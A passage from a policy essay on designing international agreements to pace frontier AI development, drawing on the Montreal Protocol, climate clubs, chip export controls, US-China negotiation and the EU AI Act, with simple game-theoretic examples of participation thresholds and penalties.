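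Signatories and outsiders could both manipulate the measurement. A signatory that regrets joining would point to whichever test makes the outsider look strongest, probably a public one, since open models have come closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones. An outsider that wants the agreement to collapse could boast about a secret model. The agreement should name the tests in advance, have an independent evaluator run them, and ignore capabilities that nobody outside the company has tested. This approach will miss some real secret models, which is another reason to keep a reserve.

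A fall in membership needs different treatment. If one member's exit immediately suspended everyone's duties, a member could threaten to leave whenever it wanted a concession, or prepare in secret and gain a head start on the day it left. A notice period of several months, during which the departing member remains bound and evaluators keep their access, would reduce both problems.

The most serious objection to suspending signatories' duties is that it would release them all to race when an outsider passes a dangerous capability level, which is just when careful development matters most. Drafters can limit this by letting signatories speed up only to the outsider's pace. At that pace (s = 1), the remaining lead stops shrinking, so signatories have no defensive reason to go faster. The duties should resume automatically once the lead recovers or the outsider joins.

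Suspension should also apply only to duties that slow signatories down. If an outsider releases a powerful model without safeguards, signatories' protections against misuse may achieve less, though they still stop people who cannot run that model. Signatories' monitoring of their own agents remains just as useful, because the outsider's model does not make those agents safer.

### Which duties need these protections

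Anthropic took up part of Sacks's challenge on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He also announced several voluntary measures, which Parekh says he described as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

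After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

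The two-week wait resembles a graduated duty, because Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every three months. A 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research about 15 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait two thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, the next model would be ready almost as soon as researchers could use the last one. Researchers could still work with older models, so research would slow by a smaller proportion. But few companies would accept the longer wait while their rivals had none.

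Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, the delay used up almost half of that lead. The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than this suggests. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

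Other measures require money or computing power more than time. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If that applied to all of the company's research, and progress was proportional to computing power, OpenAI would move at about 83 percent of its former speed. An outsider moving at that former speed would then close a three-month lead in 18 months. The real effect is probably smaller, because extra computing power usually has diminishing returns, and monitoring also prevents accidents that would cause delays.

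| Duty | Main cost | When it should bind |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting evaluators | Staff time, risk of leaks | On signature |
| Publishing risk reports and incidents | Staff time, embarrassment | On signature |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning | Computing power | On signature, with a fixed minimum |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | Two weeks to three months per model | A short wait on signature, a longer one as others join |
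| Delaying training or limiting its pace | Part of the lead | Once the threshold is met, with a right to suspend |

A company's willingness to act alone helps show where a duty belongs in the table. If several companies already do something without assurances from rivals, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with embedded evaluators, a threshold would only give the others an excuse to wait. Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded probably belongs near the top of the table for companies that already try to do it. If a developer later finds that this practice makes its models much less capable, it should have to show the evaluators its evidence before asking for an exception.

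## How the Montreal Protocol dealt with countries that stayed out

Lighter duties and suspension clauses protect signatories from outsiders, but they give outsiders no new reason to join. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, tried to give them one. They set a participation threshold, required members to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and within three years offered poorer countries money to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Economists often cite the treaty as a case where trade measures overcame free riding, though they disagree about how much those measures contributed to its success.

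The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever people release them, so a country that kept using them could free ride on other countries' cuts. It could also cause leakage by taking over the production that members gave up.

### Who had to join first

The treaty's entry clause, reproduced in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, required ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if they met both conditions by then, and otherwise 90 days after they did. A United Nations note reproduced by the legal website Qanoon confirms that they met the deadline.

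Eleven ratifications are easy to get, so the requirement that ratifying parties account for at least two-thirds of global consumption mattered more. The United States and the European Community together used well over a third of the chemicals, so the treaty could not take effect unless at least one of them ratified it. A small consumer could not block the treaty by staying out.

Like the later climate treaties, the Montreal Protocol used figures for a past year, but countries had seen this treaty coming. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) found evidence that producers had raised their output beforehand to get a higher baseline for their cuts, and that world production rose as a result. The data only allowed a comparison between the United States and the rest of the world, so the finding is suggestive. Still,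 drafters who plan to count chips as of a past date should choose a date before the talks looked likely.

### What members could not trade

Article 4 of the treaty restricted trade with "non-parties", the countries that had not joined. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the original deadlines, most of them counted from the day the treaty took effect.

| Trade with non-parties | What the 1987 text required | What members did |
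|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | A ban by 1 January 1990 | Kept the date |
| Exporting the chemicals | A ban from 1 January 1993, for developing-country members only | Extended the ban to all members in 1990 |
| Importing products that contain them | A list of products by 1 January 1992, then a ban a year after the list took effect | Adopted a list in June 1991, including refrigerators and car air conditioners |
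| Importing products made with them but not containing them | A decision by 1 January 1994 on whether a ban was feasible | Decided in 1993 that it was not |

Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs to non-members, and could not give new subsidies or loans for such exports. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt.

The export ban initially covered only developing-country members, probably because they were allowed to keep producing CFCs longer than other members. Without the ban, a non-member could have bought from them. Once the ban covered all members, a non-member that made no CFCs of its own would lose its legal supply from members.

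The members' regular meeting could exempt a non-member from these restrictions if it found that the country fully complied with the cuts and the trade rules and had reported its data. A government note from the Global Atmosphere Division gives 31 March 1993 as the deadline for reporting. A country that objected to joining for political reasons could therefore keep its trade if it showed that it was meeting the same obligations as members.

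The rules for non-parties later applied to members too. When the parties added new chemicals to the treaty, each country decided separately whether to accept the new controls. The amended Article 4 treats a country as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a member could not free ride on the new controls without losing trade in those chemicals.

The members never adopted the ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/27* asked their technical panel to study the idea and report by March 1993. Later that year, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question regularly. The decision gives no reason, but the ban would clearly have been hard to enforce, because a customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't see whether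 a circuit board was once cleaned with a CFC solvent. Penalties of this kind work best on things that inspectors can detect in the finished product, so it would be difficult to use them to penalise the way a developer trains its models.

### A penalty in the joining game

The eight-developer example shows what such a penalty does to a participation threshold. Each developer that adopts the practice loses 3.5, gives everyone a benefit of 1, and loses 0.25 to each outsider. Suppose the agreement is already in force with k members. A developer that stays out gets

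k(b + d) = 1.25k.

If it joins, it gets

(k + 1)b − c − (N − k − 1)d = 1.25k − 4.25.

Each extra member makes joining and staying out better by the same amount, so staying out is worth 4.25 more than joining whether there are two members or seven.

Suppose each member imposes a loss of t on each outsider, for example by refusing to trade with it. With k members, an outsider loses kt, which it can avoid by joining. It does better by joining once kt is greater than 4.25.

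| Members already in | Penalty on an outsider if t = 0.9 | Does it join? | Penalty if t = 0.5 | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | No | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 4.5 | Yes | 2.5 | No |
| 6 | 5.4 | Yes | 3.0 | No |
| 7 | 6.3 | Yes | 3.5 | No |

If t is 0.9, five members are enough to make a sixth join. The sixth adds to the penalty on the remaining two, so they join as well. Economists call five the tipping point. If t is 0.5, even seven members cannot make the eighth join. All eight stay in only if t is above 4.25/7, or about 0.61.

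The threshold should therefore be the smallest whole number above 4.25/t. Suppose t is 0.9 and the drafter sets the threshold at four. The four members lose 0.5 each and outsiders still do better by staying out, so no one else joins and members have good reason to leave. With a threshold of five, the agreement binds nobody until the fifth developer joins, and after that the remaining developers want to join too. All eight end up with 4.5, and nobody incurs the penalty.

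With a large enough penalty, a threshold of five can produce eight members, whereas without a penalty only a threshold of eight did. Up to three developers can then refuse without blocking the others. If each developer again has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of meeting a threshold of five is better than 99 percent, compared with 43 percent for a threshold of eight.

An import ban can also reduce leakage. If outsiders can no longer sell to members' customers, d may fall to zero, and staying out is then worth only 2.5 more than joining. Six members would then be enough at t = 0.5, a penalty that was too weak before. Members also have a reason to enforce the ban, because it protects their producers from cheaper foreign CFCs.

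A country that stayed out of the protocol lost more as more of the world market closed to it. The threshold of two thirds of world consumption happened to be a rough measure of how much of that market had closed. Eleven ratifications by countries that used hardly any CFCs would have put little pressure on those outside.

### Time and money for developing countries

Trade measures were a weak threat to countries that traded little in CFC goods and had large home markets, such as China and India. Their use of CFCs was low, but both expected it to grow as more people bought refrigerators.

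Article 5 of the 1987 treaty offered developing countries a ten-year delay in making the cuts if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. This limit was generous, since at that rate China and India, with roughly two billion people between them, would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, about half of world use in 1986. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the treaty, calls the delay a cause of instability. It also argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over payments and did not make full use of it.

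China and India stayed out until richer members offered money. In London in June 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Industrial countries agreed to provide $160 million over the first three years, and up to $80 million more if further countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. The amended treaty acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help.

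A payment can replace part of a penalty. Suppose t is 0.7 in the eight-developer example, so that five members impose a loss of 3.5 on an outsider. That loss is 0.75 less than the 4.25 the outsider gains by staying out. A payment of 0.8 would bring in a sixth developer and a payment of 0.1 a seventh, and the eighth would then join without payment. The five original members would spend a total of 0.9, and each one's payoff would rise from 0.75 to more than 4. The payments could then stop, because a developer that left the full group would lose 4.9 in penalties and gain only 4.25.

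Paying some countries to join an agreement could lead others to wait for payment too. The Montreal Protocol's fund limited this risk by paying only developing countries, a status that other governments could not easily claim. A similar rule would be harder to find for AI companies, since most of them could say they need help.

The three best-known holdouts joined within about a year of one another. China acceded in June 1991 and South Korea in February 1992. India became a party on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

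The trade penalty seems to best explain why South Korea joined. It was a major exporter of cars and household appliances, and it joined eight months after members listed car air conditioners and refrigerators as products they would stop importing from non-members. Funding seems to better explain why China and India joined, since both had made it their main demand and joined after they got it. The export ban due in January 1993 may also have sped up their decisions. None of the three joined when the treaty took effect in 1989, so reaching the participation threshold was not enough by itself to persuade them.

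### Evidence that the trade measures worked

In Barrett's 1997 model, a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty also has a minimum participation clause to coordinate governments. As in the example above, no country then restricts trade. If the rules forbid sanctions, countries cooperate less than they should. The model shows that the Montreal Protocol's design could have worked as its admirers say, but not that governments joined for that reason.

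Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested this kind of trade restriction on students in Germany, in groups of five. Each player could take 5 units or give 2 units to everyone, so a player earned more by taking, but the group earned more when a player gave. Groups could choose to link this decision to trade, in which case players who gave could trade with one another but not with players who took. Under this link, a player earned more by giving once three of the five gave if the gains from trade were high, or once four gave if they were low.

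The experiment compared two ways of deciding on the link. In one, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. In the other, the link applied only if the votes for it reached the tipping point, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute.

| Gains from trade | One vote was enough | Votes had to reach the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 of 20 groups tried it; 15 did very well and 4 failed | 19 of 20 tried it; almost all did very well |
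| Low | All 20 groups tried it; fewer than half succeeded | Three quarters tried it and succeeded |

Players were slower to adopt the link when it needed more votes, but they were much more likely to make it work and earned more overall. The advantage was larger when the gains from trade were low. This is good evidence for combining a penalty with a threshold. A penalty without a threshold left some groups worse off than if they had never tried, because players shut one another out of trade and too few contributed. However, the game applied the penalties automatically, so no player faced the hard decision of whether to carry out the threat.

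The most direct evidence on real governments comes from *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016), which uses ratification dates to estimate whether one country's joining sped up or delayed ratification by others. Free riding would cause delay, because each new member makes it more comfortable to stay outside, while tipping would speed up ratification.

Wagner found that countries sped up one another's ratification. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, reports that this effect shortened the average time to ratification by 12 percent, or 208 days. Wagner attributed the effect to trade ties, reputation and fairness, with trade apparently the strongest. The survey separately attributes an 11 percent reduction in ratification time to trade relationships.

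Seven months is a modest effect for a mechanism that is supposed to explain universal membership, but it is an average, and trade may have been decisive for a few countries. Barrett and Dannenberg say Wagner demonstrated that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. That is a stronger claim than the result Bellelli and colleagues describe, in which trade was one of three causes.

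A comparison between treaties supports the trade explanation more clearly. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of six treaties and 175 countries by the political economist Eric Neumayer. A country's imports and exports helped predict whether it would join the three treaties that restrict trade, including Montreal, but made no significant difference for the other three, which included Kyoto. If trading countries were simply more cooperative, the pattern should have appeared in all six. With so few treaties, something else about the three that restrict trade could still explain the result.

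In a 1996 report, Brack concluded that the trade measures had contributed significantly to attracting members and protecting the ozone layer. Brack also described illegal trade in CFCs as a new problem. Members now control the trade through compulsory import and export licences, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

Some evidence supports the other parts of the design too. Bellelli and colleagues cite a study of 55 environmental agreements, which found that those with participation thresholds and precise targets attracted more ratifications. Other studies they survey found that treaties offering financial or technical help were more likely to be ratified. These are correlations, and negotiators may add such clauses to treaties that would have been popular anyway.

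### Was it just cheap to comply?

Sceptics offer a simpler explanation. Ozone loss causes skin cancer, so each large country gained a great deal from its own cuts, and industry soon found affordable substitutes for CFCs. If they are right, countries had little incentive to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol, and its clauses offer few lessons for agreements where that incentive is strong.

The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, before it had a treaty, according to a 1997 OECD paper. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that making the Montreal cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in long-run benefits, even if no other country made them. Even if the benefit estimate was far too high, the benefits to the United States exceeded the costs, so it had no need to wait for others. Bellelli and colleagues also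 report a statistical study that found only weak incentives to free ride on the protocol. They warn that researchers often cannot tell whether a treaty requires more than its members would have done without it.

However, cheap compliance and trade penalties can both matter, because the less compliance costs, the smaller the penalty a treaty needs. If c in the eight-developer example falls from 3.5 to 1.5, staying out is worth only 2.25 more than joining. A penalty of t = 0.5, which was too weak at the higher cost to keep even the full group from leaving, is now enough to make everyone else join once there are five members. Substitutes may also have become cheap partly because the treaty made chemical companies confident that they would find buyers.

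The sceptics' explanation works well for the rich countries that negotiated the treaty, but less well for China and India, which waited until they had a promise of money, or for South Korea, which joined as its exports came under threat. Nor does it explain why trade predicted membership only in treaties that restrict trade. But between 1989 and 1992 the science became more alarming, substitutes improved, the fund opened and the import bans took effect, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Most plausibly, large benefits and falling costs got the treaty started, and the penalties and payments brought in countries for which those were not enough.

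On that reading, the Montreal design is weaker evidence for a practice that is costly for everyone. A penalty big enough for CFCs could be far too small for an agreement to slow AI development.

### Climate clubs

Climate change is a harder test, because cutting carbon emissions costs much more than replacing CFCs. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the agreement. The paper divides the world into 15 regions and simulates which would join under four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

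Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. A tariff of 3 percent was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation at $25 a ton, and about 5 percent was enough at $50. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. An agreement that requires more than its penalty can enforce may therefore achieve less than a more modest one.

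Nordhaus's example of the United States shows how the tariff works. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and all other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion overall, because it would avoid the $15.6 billion the tariff would cost it as an outsider and gain $36.7 billion in trade by taxing imports from the countries still outside. More than two thirds of the incentive the tariff creates for the United States to join comes from taxing those imports, and that part shrinks as more countries join.

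Nordhaus also considered duties based on the carbon used to make each import, which are closer to Montreal's narrow bans. These duties did little to increase participation, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. Montreal's bans had more force because they also cut off supplies of a chemical that outsiders needed.

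The proposal depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that all countries would agree in advance not to, but Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise isn't credible. In the eight-developer example, suppose each outsider retaliates by imposing a loss of 0.9 on each member. A developer that joins then escapes the members' penalty but exposes itself to retaliation from the remaining outsiders. This raises the tipping point from five to six, so the agreement needs a higher threshold, because five members would lose almost 2 each if nobody else joined.

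A threat can also fail because carrying it out would hurt the members. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo on countries that refuse to join a climate agreement. The embargo could be unnecessary, useless or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differed. In some cases it would have held a global agreement together, but members would not have wanted to impose it. Payments among the members could sometimes fix this by compensating those who would lose most from the embargo.

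No country has implemented Nordhaus's full scheme, so the simulations are the main evidence for it. They treat each region as a single actor that correctly weighs its economic interest, and they are more useful for showing how the penalty relates to the burden than for choosing a tariff.

### Whether trade law allows it

World trade rules generally forbid a country to treat imports from one member of the trading system worse than imports from another. They allow exceptions for protecting health and the environment, but not for arbitrary or unjustified discrimination. Brack's report considered whether Montreal's trade measures complied with these rules, then part of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. No tribunal has decided, because no government ever brought a case against the measures, and fewer countries were left outside to complain as more joined the protocol.

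Several features of the treaty would have helped defend its trade bans in a dispute. Many governments had negotiated the bans together, and Barrett and Dannenberg say that past rulings suggest the World Trade Organization would treat multilateral efforts more favourably than unilateral ones. The bans covered ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. The treaty also exempted outsiders that complied, so it penalised countries for harming the ozone layer and not simply for refusing to sign.

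Nordhaus's tariff has only the first of these features. It would apply to all imports, even those unrelated to carbon, and Nordhaus accepts that it would appear to conflict with existing treaties. He therefore proposes amending trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, but many of the countries the tariff is meant to pressure would have to agree to those amendments. Montreal's negotiators avoided that problem because bans on a few products were enough. A narrow penalty is easier to defend in law, but it influences only outsiders that depend on the products it covers.

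## Pressure and inducements for developers that stay out

To put pressure on outside developers, members of an AI agreement would have to restrict something those developers need, such as chips, computing services or customers. Trade bans like the Montreal Protocol's would not be enough, because AI developers sell little that a customs officer can stop. The restriction would also have to end when a developer joins, or it would give developers no reason to join.

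In the eight-developer example, staying out was worth 4.25 more than joining. Suppose a restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by 5. If it ends as soon as the outsider joins, joining becomes the better choice. If it stays in place regardless, the outsider is 5 worse off either way and still prefers to stay out. An outsider may also doubt a promise to lift the restriction. If it sees a 60 percent chance that members will keep their word, the expected gain from having the restriction lifted is only 3, less than the 4.25 it would give up by joining. The chance would have to be above 85 percent for joining to be the better choice.

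### Five things members could restrict

| Restriction | Who can impose it | What the outsider loses | Main way round it | Can it end on joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making tools | The United States and a few allies | Computing power | Smuggling, renting abroad, domestic chips | Yes, through new licences |
| Cloud computing | Cloud companies or their governments | Rented chips | Subsidiaries, resellers, other countries' clouds | Yes, within days |
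| Signatories' models | Each signatory | Coding help and answers to train on | Resellers, open-weight models | Yes, if the rule depends on conduct |
| Public purchasing | Governments | Public contracts | Selling through another supplier | Yes, at the next tender |
| Market access | Governments with large markets | Customers in that market | Leaving the market | Not needed if the rule binds everyone |

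Limits on chips have the longest record of these restrictions. In October 2022, the United States began limiting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that this made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power, according to written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025). Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and chip-making tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

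*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a think-tank report that distinguishes three ways Chinese companies can limit the damage from export controls: circumventing them, replacing American parts ("design-out"), and finding methods that don't need the restricted technology ("design-around"). It also cites an argument that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Feith (2026) told the Senate in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. Both could be true, since Chinese engineers can get more out of each chip even as the gap between the chips grows.

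The United States has shown that it can ease its limits on chip exports quickly. In December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell powerful AI chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Under a new rule the following month, the government began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Washington asked for money but set no conditions on how the buyers trained their models. Those chips are now a weaker inducement because China can already apply to buy them.

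The Chinese government may not want the chips as much as Chinese companies do. FDD wrote that the authorities would reportedly limit purchases of the chips and exclude them from subsidies. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. A company might sign an agreement to get these chips even if its government would prefer it to buy domestic ones.

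The threat of withholding chips also weakens as an outsider's domestic chips improve. Suppose an outsider would lose 5 if it were cut off today, and its own industry makes up a fifth of that loss each year. After one year the loss is 4, below the 4.25 needed to make it join.

AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one. A safety agreement could build on this scheme by offering better chips to countries whose developers have joined. However, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, chip limits cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

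Refusing to rent cloud computing to developers that stay out would do the most harm to start-ups without their own data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and also develop models, so the refusal would often come from a competitor. A large Chinese developer could turn to Alibaba or Tencent instead. A foreign developer could also rent through a subsidiary, and the cloud company might not know who was using its chips. The advantage over restricting chip exports is that a cloud provider can restore service almost immediately and cut it off again if the developer breaks the agreement, whereas a government cannot easily get exported chips back.

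Signatories can also stop selling access to their models. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve customers in China and companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by businesses based there. Chhabra said that no other leading developer had gone as far, so a company that Anthropic turned away in late 2025 could still look for another supplier. Open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier also make losing access less of a setback. Because Anthropic's rule depends on location and ownership, DeepSeek would not get access even if it adopted every practice in a safety agreement, so the rule gives it no reason to adopt any of them.

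Public purchasing is a much narrower tool. It could influence Amazon and Microsoft, which are outside the White House accord and sell a great deal to the American government, but it would hardly affect Chinese developers, which have few such contracts to lose. Tender rules would also have to require contractors to disclose which model a product uses. Otherwise, a contractor could build a non-signatory's open-weight model into its own software.

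### Throttling and permanent second place

The most direct proposal to use such pressure for safety is *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Chips are the most obvious thing to throttle, because they affect AI directly and the United States already controls their export.

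A simple calculation shows how such a threat could work. Let V be what a country gains by finishing first instead of second, and R what it gains from slower, safer development. Let q be the trailing country's chance of overtaking the leader without a deal, and p its chance with one. The trailing country should accept if

R > (q − p)V.

Permanent second place means p is zero. If V is 10, R is 3 and q is 40 percent, the trailing country gives up 4 to gain 3, so it refuses. Goldstein and Salib would be right about China on these numbers. If throttling would cut q to 25 percent, the country gives up only 2.5 and should accept even permanent second place.

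An offer can achieve the same result. Suppose the United States makes no threat but accepts terms that leave China a 15 percent chance of overtaking it. China again gives up 2.5 and gains 3. The United States gains too, because its chance of losing first place falls from 40 percent to 15 percent and it gets the benefit of safer development. The threat could backfire if throttling mainly pushed China to build a better chip industry. If that raised q to 50 percent, China would give up 5 by accepting permanent second place, and would be less willing to deal than before.

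It is unclear whether China objects to second place itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between a leading and a trailing country and finds that both gain if both hold back. Mutual racing is also stable, so the gains do not guarantee a deal. In the model, an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond if the other secretly pushes ahead. This suggests a trailing country might tolerate being second if it could detect an American breakout early enough. It would then want inspections of American data centres more than it wanted parity.

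*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical scenario in which China stays behind in AI but still gets something it wants from a deal. An American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the American side. China might also get the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of the economic gains.

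Amodei's plan instead calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", as Amodei restated it in November. There are good reasons to hold them during talks. The controls help preserve the lead that makes an American slowdown possible, and a negotiator who relaxes them beforehand has less to offer. But q already reflects any control that is in place, so holding the controls whatever China does gives it no reason to sign. To change China's decision, the United States has to threaten to tighten them or offer to ease them.

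The two positions are compatible if Washington keeps its controls until there is a deal and says in advance which ones it would ease and what evidence of compliance it would need first. Leaving chip controls out of September's talks on an incident alert system probably made it easier to agree on a narrow measure. Chip controls would be much harder to leave out of talks about the speed of AI development, which depends on computing power.

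China can also retaliate. It does about 85 percent of the world's rare-earth refining and makes 90 percent of rare-earth permanent magnets, according to RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*. Chipmakers, car companies and arms manufacturers all need these materials. In autumn 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports, which forced the United States to delay a major expansion of its export controls as part of a one-year truce, as The Wire China (2025) reported. Chinese leaders would remember this if they were threatened with throttling again.

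A broader trade threat would also have gone against the direction of policy. The most concrete result of the September 2026 summit was a plan for mutual tariff cuts. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* (2026) estimated that the cuts would raise annual goods exports by $10.3 billion for the United States and $11.0 billion for China. Cancelling them would therefore cost the United States about as much as it would cost China.

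China is also unlikely to respond quickly to pressure. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes a government more interested in strengthening its long-term position than in breakthroughs with the current president. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the United States and China to start by sharing their concerns about losing control of AI models and discussing how to slow development. Such talks would be an easy way to learn whether China would accept a deal without being threatened. If it would not, a credible offer to ease specific controls seems a better next step than throttling, because it doesn't invite retaliation.

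### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

A group of governments could make chip limits harder to evade than the United States could alone. On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect the supply chains behind AI. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and chip production. They also called for each country to enforce its own protections more strongly and proposed five working groups.

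The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that by the summer included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is unfocused and not binding, but considers it the best group available for the job. The declaration leaves the hard work to later talks. According to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, it created neither a joint list of restricted technologies nor a binding system of export limits on China.

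Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important places in chip production, were not among the first ten signatories. The Dutch government's position matters more than most because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Guancha reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, but that some EU members feared the American rules were too broad and would limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported the resistance a few days before the signing.

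In Beijing's brief official response, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). Asked whether the pact would affect the next meeting between the two presidents, Mao said only that the two sides were in communication. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a more combative article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that cutting China out would raise costs and slow development for everyone. It also cited an AP report that export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia in the Chinese market.

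The Chinese state newspaper's point about domestic chipmakers agrees with some Western analysis, although such a newspaper would be expected to say that restrictions do not work. Its complaint about exclusion is more useful to a drafter. The State Department described the pact as protection against theft, hostile acquisition and dependence on a few suppliers. These aims do not depend on how a country's developers train or test their models, so Chinese companies could not earn better treatment by adopting a safety practice. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could exempt an outsider that complied with the treaty's controls.

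The pact could still become useful if the working group on security kept a separate list of restrictions that would end when a developer, or its government, accepted the safety agreement and an evaluator confirmed compliance. Members would have to keep the list short, because if they put every sensitive technology on it, China would know that the United States would never consider it safe to lift the restrictions.

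### Law for developers that refuse to sign

A government can also regulate a developer that hasn't joined an agreement. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. They must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the documentation duties are lighter for most open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group, and releasing it openly does not exempt the developer from these additional duties.

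In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. About two dozen companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers had not signed.

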